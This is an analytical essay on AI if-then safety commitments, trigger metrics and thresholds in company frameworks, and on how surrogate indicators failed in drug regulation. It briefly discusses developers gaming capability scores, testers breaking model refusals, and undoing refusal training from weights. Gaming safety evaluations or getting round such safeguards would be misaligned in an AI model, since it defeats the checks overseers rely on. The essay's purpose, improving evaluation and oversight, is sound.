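# When short-term indicators mislead about long-run outcomes in technology governance

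## If-then commitments and the early indicators they rely on

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that requires a stated safeguard, or a halt, if a stated condition is met. Several AI companies have made such commitments about their most capable models, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them. As with earlier technologies, regulators and companies usually have to act before they can see the outcome that matters, because nobody can prevent deaths or emissions that already appear in the statistics. They therefore act on something they can measure today and hope that it tracks the outcome.

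Suppose an AI developer fears that its chatbot may one day coach an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The *outcome*, the long-run result that a rule exists to secure or prevent, is deaths in such an attack. The developer needs to act before any deaths occur, so it can ask each new model a few hundred laboratory troubleshooting questions and record the share answered correctly. That share is an *indicator*, something people measure early because they expect it to track the outcome. If the developer promises to lock a model down once it answers half the questions correctly, the score becomes a *trigger metric*, the indicator whose value decides whether the commitment takes effect, and 50% is the *threshold*. The *lead time* is the gap between the commitment taking effect and the danger arriving. If a model scores 50% in March and the first model that could coach a novice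 appears in September, the developer has six months to get its safeguards working.

Now suppose the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous questions and wants to know whether this prevents attacks. It has no attacks to count, so it pays testers to break the refusals and records how often they succeed. Their success rate is a *surrogate*, an indicator used in place of the outcome to judge whether an action works. The plan also assumes that the raw materials stay hard to get. The share of DNA-synthesis firms that screen their customers' orders would be a *signpost*, an indicator that people watch to see whether a plan's assumptions still hold.

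Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its meaning once people are rewarded or penalized for it. If a score of 50% blocks a product launch, the developer has a reason to lower the score to 49% without making the model any less dangerous. Changing the measured number without changing the outcome it should track is called *gaming*.

### Capability, test, safeguard

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on if-then commitments in 2023 with the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, described them in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In the general form he gives, the developer commits that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay deployment or even development until they are.

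Karnofsky's worked example is the weapons coach. The "if" is a *tripwire capability*, in this case a model's ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He pictured someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and he offered 10% as a possible floor for "substantial". The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

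An if-then commitment needs a test to show whether the "if" has been met, and Karnofsky acknowledged a gap between what people want to know and what they can measure. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give one group of novices the model and another group only search engines and textbooks, tell both to build and release a weapon, and compare the results. Laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, would come fairly close, but they are slow and expensive. A cheaper option is to have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat, find out where novices most need help, and turn the transcripts into automated tests. In 2024, developers mostly used even simpler tests made up of questions about chemistry and biology.

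Such questions are strictly easier than the feared task, so a model that cannot answer them is very unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but one that can may or may not be. The test therefore stops providing reassurance as scores rise. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed preparing for this with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In one such test, the model would guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in real use, but the developer would have no practical way to show this, and should therefore assume a strong possibility of danger and act.

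*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have already saturated one set of long-form questions on biological threats, and that the best models score about 52% on a virology troubleshooting test on which experts average about 22%. Yet in the few trials that follow the whole path to a weapon, it finds that the help a model gives is still low and uncertain. A developer that looked only at the question sets would think it was already well past the tripwire.

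Test scores can also mislead for reasons other than difficulty. A model may look weak because testers prompted it badly or didn't give it useful tools. Drawing out a model's full ability before scoring it is called *elicitation*. Memorising similar problems during training can also make a model look stronger than it is. To handle the general uncertainty, Karnofsky proposed a buffer, in which the safeguard takes effect when tests suggest that the capability is near rather than when it is plainly present. This provides lead time but causes some false alarms.

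In his second paper, Karnofsky looked for threats that would justify a tripwire. A model might pose them fairly soon, and they had a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion. They also had to be hard to guard against, since a developer should apply any quick, cheap fix now. These criteria exclude AI-assisted fraud, for example, because banks would notice the early cases and strengthen their defences before the losses grew too large. Six candidates met the criteria: coaching a novice in chemical or biological weapons, helping a modest state weapons programme produce far deadlier ones, making mass persuasion much cheaper, strengthening a modest state's cyber operations, greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of software flaws, and automating AI research itself.

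### Why advocates preferred a condition to a date

The case for if-then rules developed during a debate over "evidence-based" AI policy. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, argued that no AI system had yet caused a catastrophe and that lawmakers should wait for evidence. A commentary in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, replied that waiting for this evidence would mean waiting for a catastrophe. If lawmakers began only after a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, legislating might take another 24 months, and the rules could come too late.

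Acting at once, by contrast, would impose strong, costly safeguards on many models that pose no such risk, based on forecasts that experts dispute. People who disagree about those forecasts can still agree to a conditional rule. Those who expect the dangerous capability next year expect the safeguards to take effect then, while those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for some testing and little else. Karnofsky also saw practical gains in giving test designers a definite target and security teams something like a deadline. A company that forecasts the capability in a given number of years can work out how many people it must hire before then.

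This is a good argument, but it depends heavily on the test. The two camps still disagree about the danger, so under a conditional rule they will disagree about which metric to use as the trigger and how high to set the threshold. Anyone who thinks the risk is imminent will want a low threshold and a wide buffer, and will never fully trust a reassuring result. Karnofsky conceded that testers will probably never be able to rule out that a model has a tripwire capability, and that the approach is unlikely to be conservative enough for people who think the risks are huge and close. He also thought it a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, and he did not expect voluntary promises to survive a race for large commercial rewards. He suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause for when a rival that ignores them is about to build something more capable.

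Even supporters disagreed about enforcement. Some wanted the commitments to stay voluntary, while others wanted governments to write the conditions and impose them. The *Transformer* commentary favoured requiring companies by law to write commitments and keep them, but letting the companies decide the contents. It argued that nobody yet knew enough to set the contents in law. California later adopted a similar approach.

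### From one company's policy to law

Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023. The policy defined "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of labs that handle dangerous microbes, and paired levels of capability with required safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic's core promise was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework that it marked "Beta". The version history in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* begins on 17 May 2024.

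Governments then adopted the format. Around the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without mitigation, to explain how they chose them, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model whose risk they could not bring below the thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Anterola and colleagues relay METR's finding that nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds and eight contain conditions for halting development. The three policies without capability thresholds are not if-then commitments in Karnofsky's sense, because they don't specify which capabilities would trigger action.

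GovAI describes the company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Regulation now shapes company frameworks as well. In May 2026 OpenAI issued a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its internal practice (OpenAI, 2026).

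Anterola and colleagues point out that California can penalise a developer under SB 53 for failing to follow its own framework, but not for missing a threshold common to all developers, because no such threshold exists. The law defines the catastrophe it is concerned with as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, but it leaves the choice of early indicator to the company. This discourages precise triggers, because a developer that writes one takes on more legal risk than a developer that writes a vague one.

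The companies also keep changing their frameworks. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### What the main frameworks measure

The table lists the conditions in the three longest-running frameworks. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the newest version at the start of December. OpenAI's come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind's use the September 2025 wording that Anterola and colleagues reproduce, but the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has since added a tier of lower "tracked" levels for some risks.

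| Developer | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, v3.4 | Model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of catastrophic potential. Higher level: model substitutes for scarce world-class experts. | No threshold | Model could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly through automation. |
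| OpenAI, v2 | High: model gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats. Critical: an expert could create a highly dangerous new one, or the model could do the whole job alone. | High: model automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and executes novel attacks from a stated goal. | A generation's improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. |
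| Google DeepMind, v3.0 | Help to actors with low to medium resources adds expected harm "at severe scale". | Help with high-impact attacks adds expected harm "at severe scale". | Developers have used the model to speed up AI development, and progress runs substantially faster than historical rates. |

Most of these entries describe a capability or a harm. Very few contain a number, and hardly any name a test. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The companies have published thresholds in words and left the trigger metric largely to later judgement. Google DeepMind adds internal "alert thresholds", designed to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. These explicitly allow for lead time, though the alert may draw on expert opinion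 as well as scores.

The companies' commitments differ most on cyberattacks. OpenAI's condition concerns what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's concerns how much harm would follow, so the same model could meet OpenAI's "High" level but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has no condition for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues illustrate the consequences with two models from April 2026, which evaluators tested on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High, added safeguards and opened a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten, but no protocol in Anthropic's policy took effect because the policy had no cyber threshold.

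With only ten attempts, two successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so the ranking of the two models is less certain than the fact that both could finish the attack. Anthropic may still have taken precautions without a threshold, but no published condition obliged it to, and outsiders had no commitment to hold it to. The stakes rose in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model that the company judged to meet its Critical cyber level. Anterola and colleagues had found no equivalent to that level at either rival.

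The three companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons are worded much alike, each describing real help to an attacker with modest skills or funding. Their conclusions about their own models differ more. Anthropic declared its threshold provisionally crossed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High later that year, while stating that it lacked definitive evidence. In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. Gemini may have been less useful to an attacker, or "additional expected harm at severe scale" may be a harder condition to meet than "meaningful" help. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, since the companies often rely on their own unpublished tests.

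The companies' thresholds for AI research may be closer than they look. Anthropic's is double the usual pace, meaning two years' progress in one, and OpenAI's is five times the pace for several months. Anterola and colleagues compare them by the extra progress each implies over the trend. Doubling the pace for twelve months gives (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months of extra progress. Five times the pace for *m* months gives (5 − 1) × *m*, which is also 12 when *m* is 3. The match depends on reading "several months" as three and on the two companies using the same baseline, and neither is certain. OpenAI measures against 2024, whereas earlier versions of Anthropic's threshold used 2018 to 2024. Google DeepMind's term, "substantially", is vague enough to be consistent with both.

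### What older cases can and cannot show

AI developers have almost no record of outcomes against which to check such indicators. Anterola and colleagues put the base rate of sophisticated modern biological attacks at effectively zero, so nobody can compare a model's test scores with later attacks. In older fields, people could eventually compare indicators with outcomes. Drug regulators approved medicines based on laboratory measurements and could later count deaths. Energy planners acted on forecasts that anyone can now compare with what happened. Internet regulators relied on companies' self-reported figures, and people have since had time to examine what those figures left out.

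Such cases can show the steps by which an indicator fails to predict its outcome, and therefore what to ask a developer who offers a test score as grounds for releasing a model. They cannot show how often indicators fail. Most of the best-known cases are known because something went wrong, and an indicator that stayed reliable for thirty years rarely gets a case study. Ten documented failures might come from a field in which most indicators fail or from one in which hardly any do, and we cannot tell which without a list of the successes. For the same reason, the history of drug approval cannot supply a failure rate for AI triggers.

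## Testing whether an indicator stands for the outcome: lessons from drug approval

Regulators have learned from decades of approving drugs on early indicators to ask whether changing an indicator changes the outcome, which is a harder question than whether the two are correlated. For example, people with grey hair are more likely to die in the next ten years, but dyeing their hair doesn't lower that risk.

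### Heart drugs that improved the indicator

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers before the chambers have filled with blood. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a quivering that stops the heart from pumping. Survivors with many extra beats were also more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s had good reason to expect drugs that suppressed the beats to save lives.

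The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one of these drugs, flecainide, in 1985 for a more dangerous rhythm disorder. By then, safety data had linked it to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. In 1987, researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to test whether suppressing the extra beats prevented deaths.

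The patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, usually with few symptoms or none. Doctors first gave them the drugs openly, looking for one that reduced the extra beats. Only patients whose extra beats fell by 80–90% went on to the main trial, according to the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine. Researchers then randomly assigned these patients to the drug that had worked for them or to a matching placebo. Everyone who received a drug in the main trial had therefore already responded to it, which made the trial a favorable test of the indicator.

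The final analysis covers 1,498 patients on encainide, flecainide or their placebos, whom researchers followed for ten months on average.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

According to the totals in NEJM Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, 8.3% of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% of those on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The researchers had already stopped both drugs in 1989. They kept testing a third, moricizine, but ended that phase early too because more patients were dying on it.

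Fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups, so doctors could not have detected the danger by watching for these other warning signs. The researchers could not explain how the drugs killed people.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied this result too broadly, to patients unlike those in the trial, including people with other kinds of heart disease. The objection is fair, because the trial showed that these drugs harmed people who had recently had heart attacks but didn't establish how they affect other patients.

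After the trial, doctors could still use extra heartbeats to identify patients at higher risk. The mistake was to assume that suppressing those beats with a drug made a patient as safe as someone who never had many. AI developers can make the same mistake with a trigger metric. If a developer locks down any model that answers many weapons questions correctly, the score only has to correlate with the danger. If the developer then trains the model to score lower and offers the lower score as evidence of safety, it is using the score as a surrogate and needs evidence that lowering the score in this way also lowers the danger.

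### What Prentice required of a surrogate

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would have to satisfy. He wanted a trial that found an effect on the surrogate, or found none, to settle the same question for the outcome. He wrote his conditions in terms of the risk of an event at each moment, but a simpler version is now common. Let T be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, and let P(Y | T) be the distribution of outcomes among people with a given treatment. The four criteria, which *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* gives in words, are then:

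- The treatment affects the outcome: P(Y | T) ≠ P(Y).
- The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | T) ≠ P(S).
- The outcome depends on the surrogate: P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y).
- For people with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome: P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

The equation in the list requires the surrogate to account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Suppression of extra heartbeats did not meet this requirement. The heart drugs suppressed the extra beats, but patients who took them died more than twice as often as patients who did not.

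Few treatments could meet this requirement, because most drugs act on the body in more than one way. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". It is also hard to confirm, because no finite trial can prove that two distributions are exactly equal. Researchers usually check instead whether the treatment's effect on the outcome stops being statistically significant once they adjust for the surrogate. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* used this check, among other tests, for a multiple sclerosis drug. However, a small trial may find no remaining effect only because it has too few patients to detect one.

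The check also requires data on the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome for the same people. Researchers therefore have to wait for the outcome at least once, and a marker that passes for one treatment can still fail for another. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for planning trials around surrogates, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

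### How a better indicator can accompany a worse outcome

A surrogate can fail to show even whether a treatment helps or harms. A treatment can make the outcome worse even though it raises the surrogate on average and a higher surrogate improves the outcome on average. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, which *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines formally.

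A simple formula is enough to produce it. Suppose that higher values of Y are better and that Y = 2S − 5T, where T is 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for everyone else. The treatment raises S by 1. It therefore changes Y by (2 × 1) − (5 × 1) = −3. The gain of 2 comes through the surrogate, and the loss of 5 comes by some other route that the surrogate doesn't register. Here are three people, with and without the treatment:

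| Person | S untreated | Y untreated | S treated | Y treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

In both the untreated and treated groups, people with a higher S have a higher Y. S and Y are still positively correlated across all six cases, though more weakly. Yet the treatment raises everyone's S and lowers everyone's Y by three points.

Correlations that look strong don't rule this out. Suppose treatment and surrogate have a correlation of 0.6, and surrogate and outcome a correlation of 0.7. It is tempting to multiply them and expect a correlation of 0.42 between treatment and outcome, but that is only right if the surrogate carries the whole effect. Otherwise the three correlations merely have to be consistent with one another, which allows anything in the range

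0.6 × 0.7 ± √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0.42 ± 0.57,

or from about −0.15 to 0.99. The treatment might be almost perfectly good for people or mildly bad for them. The two known correlations guarantee a positive one between treatment and outcome only if their squares add up to more than 1. Here they add up to 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.85. With the treatment correlation fixed at 0.6, the surrogate would need a correlation above 0.8 with the outcome.

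The paradox can occur without a harmful side effect. Suppose a drug raises S by 3 in half of all patients, for whom S has no effect on Y. In the other half it lowers S by 1, and for them each unit of S adds 2 to Y. Averaged over all patients, the drug raises S by 1 and each unit of S adds 1 to Y, but the drug lowers Y by 1 because it lowers S in the only patients for whom S affects Y. Hidden common causes can also produce the paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how, when something unmeasured influences both short- and long-term behaviour, a change to a digital service could raise users' engagement now and reduce the number who stay.

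Statisticians have spent nearly twenty years looking for conditions that rule out the paradox, according to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026). *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives one set. Within each group, a higher surrogate value must go with a better outcome. The treatment must not shift any part of the surrogate's distribution down. And among people with the same surrogate value, the treated must do no worse than the untreated. The example in the table fails the last condition, because when S is 5, the outcome is 10 without treatment and 5 with it. Confirming that condition requires outcome data from treated people, or a very good reason to believe that the treatment does no harm by routes other than the surrogate.

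### Combining several early measures

If a treatment works through several routes, it makes sense to measure several of them. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. It uses data from an experiment, which show who received the treatment and how participants did in the short run, and a set of older records, which show people's short-term and long-term results but need not show who was treated.

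The researchers first use the records to work out the average long-term outcome for people with given short-term results S and background characteristics X:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

The *surrogate index* is a person's long-run outcome as predicted from their short-term results, using past records. Researchers calculate it for everyone in the experiment and subtract the control group's average from the treated group's. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If past records show that each maths point adds half a percentage point to the chance of finishing school, and each reading point adds one, the predicted gain is (4 × 0.5) + (2 × 1) = 4 percentage points.

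The method rests on three assumptions. First, the treated and untreated groups in the experiment must be alike before treatment, which random assignment ensures. Second, the short-term measures must together satisfy Prentice's requirement that the treatment makes no further difference once they are known. Third, people with the same short-term results and background must have the same long-term prospects in the experiment as in the records. Athey and colleagues call the third assumption comparability and point out that earlier researchers relied on it without stating it. They also prove that one cannot tell from the two data sets alone whether the assumptions hold.

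Clickbait shows why it helps to measure more than one indicator. Suppose a company learns from informative advertisements that people who click are more likely to buy. It then tries a clickbait advertisement, gets many clicks and wrongly predicts many sales. If it also measures how long people stay on the website, its error will probably be smaller, though perhaps not negligible.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, where a randomised trial had followed people for nine years. Over that period, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the long-term results and tried to predict them from early Riverside data and records from three other Californian sites. Using the first six quarters, they predicted an effect of 6.1 points. Treating the average effect over those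 six quarters as the long-term effect would have given 11.7 points, which was too high because the early gains faded. Some technology companies use that shortcut, sometimes multiplying the early effect by a conversion factor, according to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026).

The result is impressive, but the researchers knew six quarters were enough only because they already had the long-run results. The index predicted an effect of only 1.1 points with one quarter of data and 3.3 with two, so an analyst in the programme's second year would not have known how long to wait. When Athey and colleagues checked their assumptions against the full data, the surrogacy assumption looked reasonable by the sixth quarter but the comparability assumption failed, although the prediction was still good. Without the surrogacy assumption, the data could only place the effect between a loss of 18.6 points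 and a gain of 12.4, so most of the apparent precision came from that assumption.

A second test, in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), concerned company revenue. After the first month, a surrogate index, which uses early figures to forecast the long-term outcome, gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. But when the researchers chose whom to target by maximising revenue over the first one to six months, the resulting policy did not detectably beat what the company was already doing.

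An AI developer has no record of catastrophic attacks to learn from, so it could build such an index only for a nearer outcome, such as how much a model helps novices in a hands-on laboratory trial. It could learn from past models how scores on cheap tests relate to that help, then use the relationship to predict how much a new model would help. The prediction would rely on old and new models being comparable, which is doubtful whenever developers change how they train them. The same doubt applies to using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, as a surrogate for what the model can do.

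### How often cancer surrogates held up

Since 1992 the FDA has had an accelerated approval pathway for drugs that treat serious conditions with no good alternative. A company can win approval by showing that its drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, such as the share of tumours that shrink. It must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients do benefit. Together, these trials show how often improvements in the surrogates were followed by benefits to patients.

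Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, counted 129 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs between 2013 and 2023, treating each use of a drug separately. Among the 46 approvals that were more than five years old, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 (43%) and had failed to show either for 19 (41%). The other seven had no results yet, so the final success rate could be anywhere from 43% to 59%.

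Some of the drugs that failed to show a benefit might have shown one in a larger or longer trial, as AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) notes. But some of the 20 successes may have had benefits too small to matter to patients. The count also includes only drugs that had already convinced the FDA, so it probably overstates how well surrogates predict benefits in general. A fair reading is that surrogates that experts considered reasonably likely to predict a benefit did so about half the time.

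The FDA's next decisions are just as relevant to AI rules. It gave regular approval to 29 of the 46, so at least nine got it without being shown to help patients live longer or better. Of all 48 conversions to regular approval in the decade, 19 relied on longer survival, 28 relied on a further surrogate (most often the time before the cancer grew or the patient died), and one went ahead despite a negative confirmatory trial. Edward Cliff, the study's senior author, warned that the FDA loses much of its leverage once it grants regular approval, because it is then harder to get further trials finished or withdraw the drug.

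Many companies were slow to do the confirmatory trials. Between 1992 and 2020, nearly half of the uses with accelerated approval had no completed confirmatory trial, according to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that drugs with larger benefits finished these trials sooner, so a late trial is a reason for a doctor to be warier of a drug.

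The process has improved in one respect. Liu and colleagues found that the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period. The FDA can also refuse to rely on promising early signs. In November 2026 it rejected ivonescimab for a form of lung cancer because the drug had not initially extended survival (Gardner, 2026, *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*).

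An AI developer that releases a model because its safeguards did well in tests takes a similar risk. Since the release would otherwise become permanent by default, a sensible rule would require the developer to name the follow-up study and its deadline in advance, and to restrict the model if the study is late.

### Why viral load worked and amyloid is still in dispute

HIV viral load, the amount of the virus in the blood, is one of medicine's best surrogates. Untreated infection can take years to cause serious illness, so a trial that waited for illness or death would be long, large and expensive. Instead, researchers usually compare treatments by the share of patients whose viral load is below 50 copies per millilitre, most often at 48 weeks, according to *Comparing the efficacy of efavirenz and boosted lopinavir using viremia copy-years*. *Clinical trial simulation of antiviral drugs*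 lists viral suppression as an accepted surrogate for HIV.

HIV's biology makes viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, an unusually good indicator. The virus causes the disease, and the drugs work by stopping it from copying itself, so nearly all of their benefit should come through lower viral load. Viral load also tracks the outcome well. Shoko and Chikobvu (2019), in *A superiority of viral load over CD4 cell count when predicting mortality*, found that among patients on therapy it predicted deaths better than the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys.

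To justify using viral load as a surrogate for illness, HIV researchers need more than evidence that it predicts illness. They also have randomised trials that recorded treatment, viral load and illness in the same people. One trial enrolled 1,763 couples in which one partner had HIV, and compared immediate with delayed treatment. *A Surrogate Measure for Time-Varying Biomarkers in Randomized Clinical Trials* used data from this trial to assess viral load as a surrogate for severe illness and transmission. A low viral load does not show whether a drug damages the kidneys, so trials have to track side effects separately.

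Amyloid seemed to have similar advantages. This protein builds up in plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and people with certain inherited mutations both accumulate more of it and develop the disease. In *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*, Chen, Hutchison and colleagues (2026) argue that a reduction in amyloid can stand in for clinical benefit. Several of them work for Biogen, which helped develop two of the drugs that reduce amyloid.

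The first of these, aducanumab, received accelerated approval in June 2021 because it removed amyloid. Two large trials had already produced conflicting results. In one, patients on the high dose declined more slowly than those on placebo. In the other, the high-dose patients did slightly worse, although the drug had removed amyloid from their brains too. Chen and colleagues attribute the bad result to a few patients with very fast decline and to lower doses than planned, but researchers found these explanations only after seeing the data. Aducanumab later left the market.

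Lecanemab received accelerated approval on the same surrogate in January 2023. This time the surrogate predicted the outcome correctly. The drug slowed patients' decline in the larger trial, and the FDA gave full approval in July. A third drug, donanemab, also cleared amyloid and slowed decline. A fourth, gantenerumab, removed only part of the amyloid and missed its main goal in both of its large trials, as *Examining amyloid reduction as a surrogate endpoint through latent class analysis* describes.

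Chen and colleagues report that, across trials of the newer drugs, treatment groups with larger reductions in amyloid also tended to have larger benefits, with a correlation of 0.78. Without the group that had the bad aducanumab result, the correlation is 0.84. They acknowledge that such a correlation is necessary for a surrogate but not sufficient.

In April 2026 the medical evidence organisation Cochrane reached a much less favourable conclusion. Its review, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, pooled 17 trials with 20,342 participants and found that the drugs probably made little or no difference to memory and thinking after 18 months. It also found brain swelling in 119 of every 1,000 people on the drugs, compared with 12 of every 1,000 on placebo, though many cases may have been visible only on a scan.

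Many Alzheimer's researchers objected to the pooling. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) reports that only two of the 17 trials tested drugs now in use, while 12 tested drugs that had missed their main goals. The objection has merit, especially for the older drugs that barely reduced amyloid, because the failure of a drug that doesn't change the surrogate reveals little about what happens when another drug does.

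But part of the dispute is about the size of the benefit. *Re-evaluation of the efficacy and safety of anti-Aβ monoclonal antibodies (lecanemab/donanemab)* pooled studies of only the two successful drugs and found a benefit of about half a point on an 18-point scale of dementia severity. A correlation of 0.8 cannot show whether that is worthwhile, because correlation measures how consistently two things move together, not how far one moves when the other does. On present evidence, clearing most of the amyloid probably slows the disease a little, but it is a poor guide to whether patients or their families will notice.

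In AI safety, too, an indicator can improve much more than the outcome it stands for. Suppose new safeguards cut the success rate of testers who try to break a model's refusals from 20% to 2%. Attackers who can try a hundred times may still succeed almost as often as before. To know how much safer the model is, the developer needs to know how much real misuse falls when the testers' success rate falls by a given amount.

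### Cheaper research, fewer drugs per dollar

Indicators can mislead about a whole industry as well as a single drug. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues pointed out that pharmaceutical companies' research tools had improved greatly over several decades while their output per dollar had fallen. Chemists could make and screen vastly more compounds, and the cost of reading DNA had collapsed. Yet the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They named this trend *Eroom's law*, spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the long exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

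Anyone who had judged progress by the number of compounds screened per dollar would have expected many more new medicines than appeared. Screening more compounds may still have helped, since other factors could have caused the shortfall. Scannell and colleagues offered several explanations, including stricter regulators, overspending, and the difficulty of improving on good existing drugs. They also suspected that companies had relied too heavily on brute-force screening.

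New drugs per dollar is also an imperfect indicator. It includes drugs that the FDA approves on a surrogate endpoint, whether or not they extend anyone's life, and it counts a cure for a common disease the same as a minor variant of an old pill.

### Questions to ask about a proposed indicator

Anyone who proposes an indicator for an AI commitment should be able to answer these questions. When the real outcome is too rare or too terrible to wait for, "the outcome" means the closest measurable substitute, such as a novice's success at a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty.

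1. Will people use the indicator only to spot danger, or also to show that a safeguard works? Showing that a safeguard works requires evidence that changing the indicator changes the outcome.
2. Has anyone deliberately moved the indicator and then measured the outcome? Results from several different methods are worth more than repeated results from one, because each method may have its own side effects.
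3. How else could the action affect the outcome? A developer that trains a model to refuse weapons questions should also test whether someone with the model's weights can undo the training.
4. How much does the outcome change when the indicator changes by a given amount, and how uncertain is that figure?
5. How closely do the new cases resemble those that supplied the evidence? A relationship that held for chatbots may not hold for agents that can run software and order supplies.
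6. Was the supporting study large enough to reveal a bad indicator? If it had only a handful of models or participants, finding no problem is weak reassurance.
7. Would a second or third measure catch something that this one misses, and what evidence decides how much weight each gets?
8. Who produced the evidence, and would they profit from a favourable answer? If so, someone else should be able to repeat the analysis with the same data.
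9. Which later study will check the indicator against the outcome, who will pay for it, and what happens if it is late or the result is bad? The rule should also allow for good news, as US health officials did when they relaxed their guidelines on recombinant DNA.

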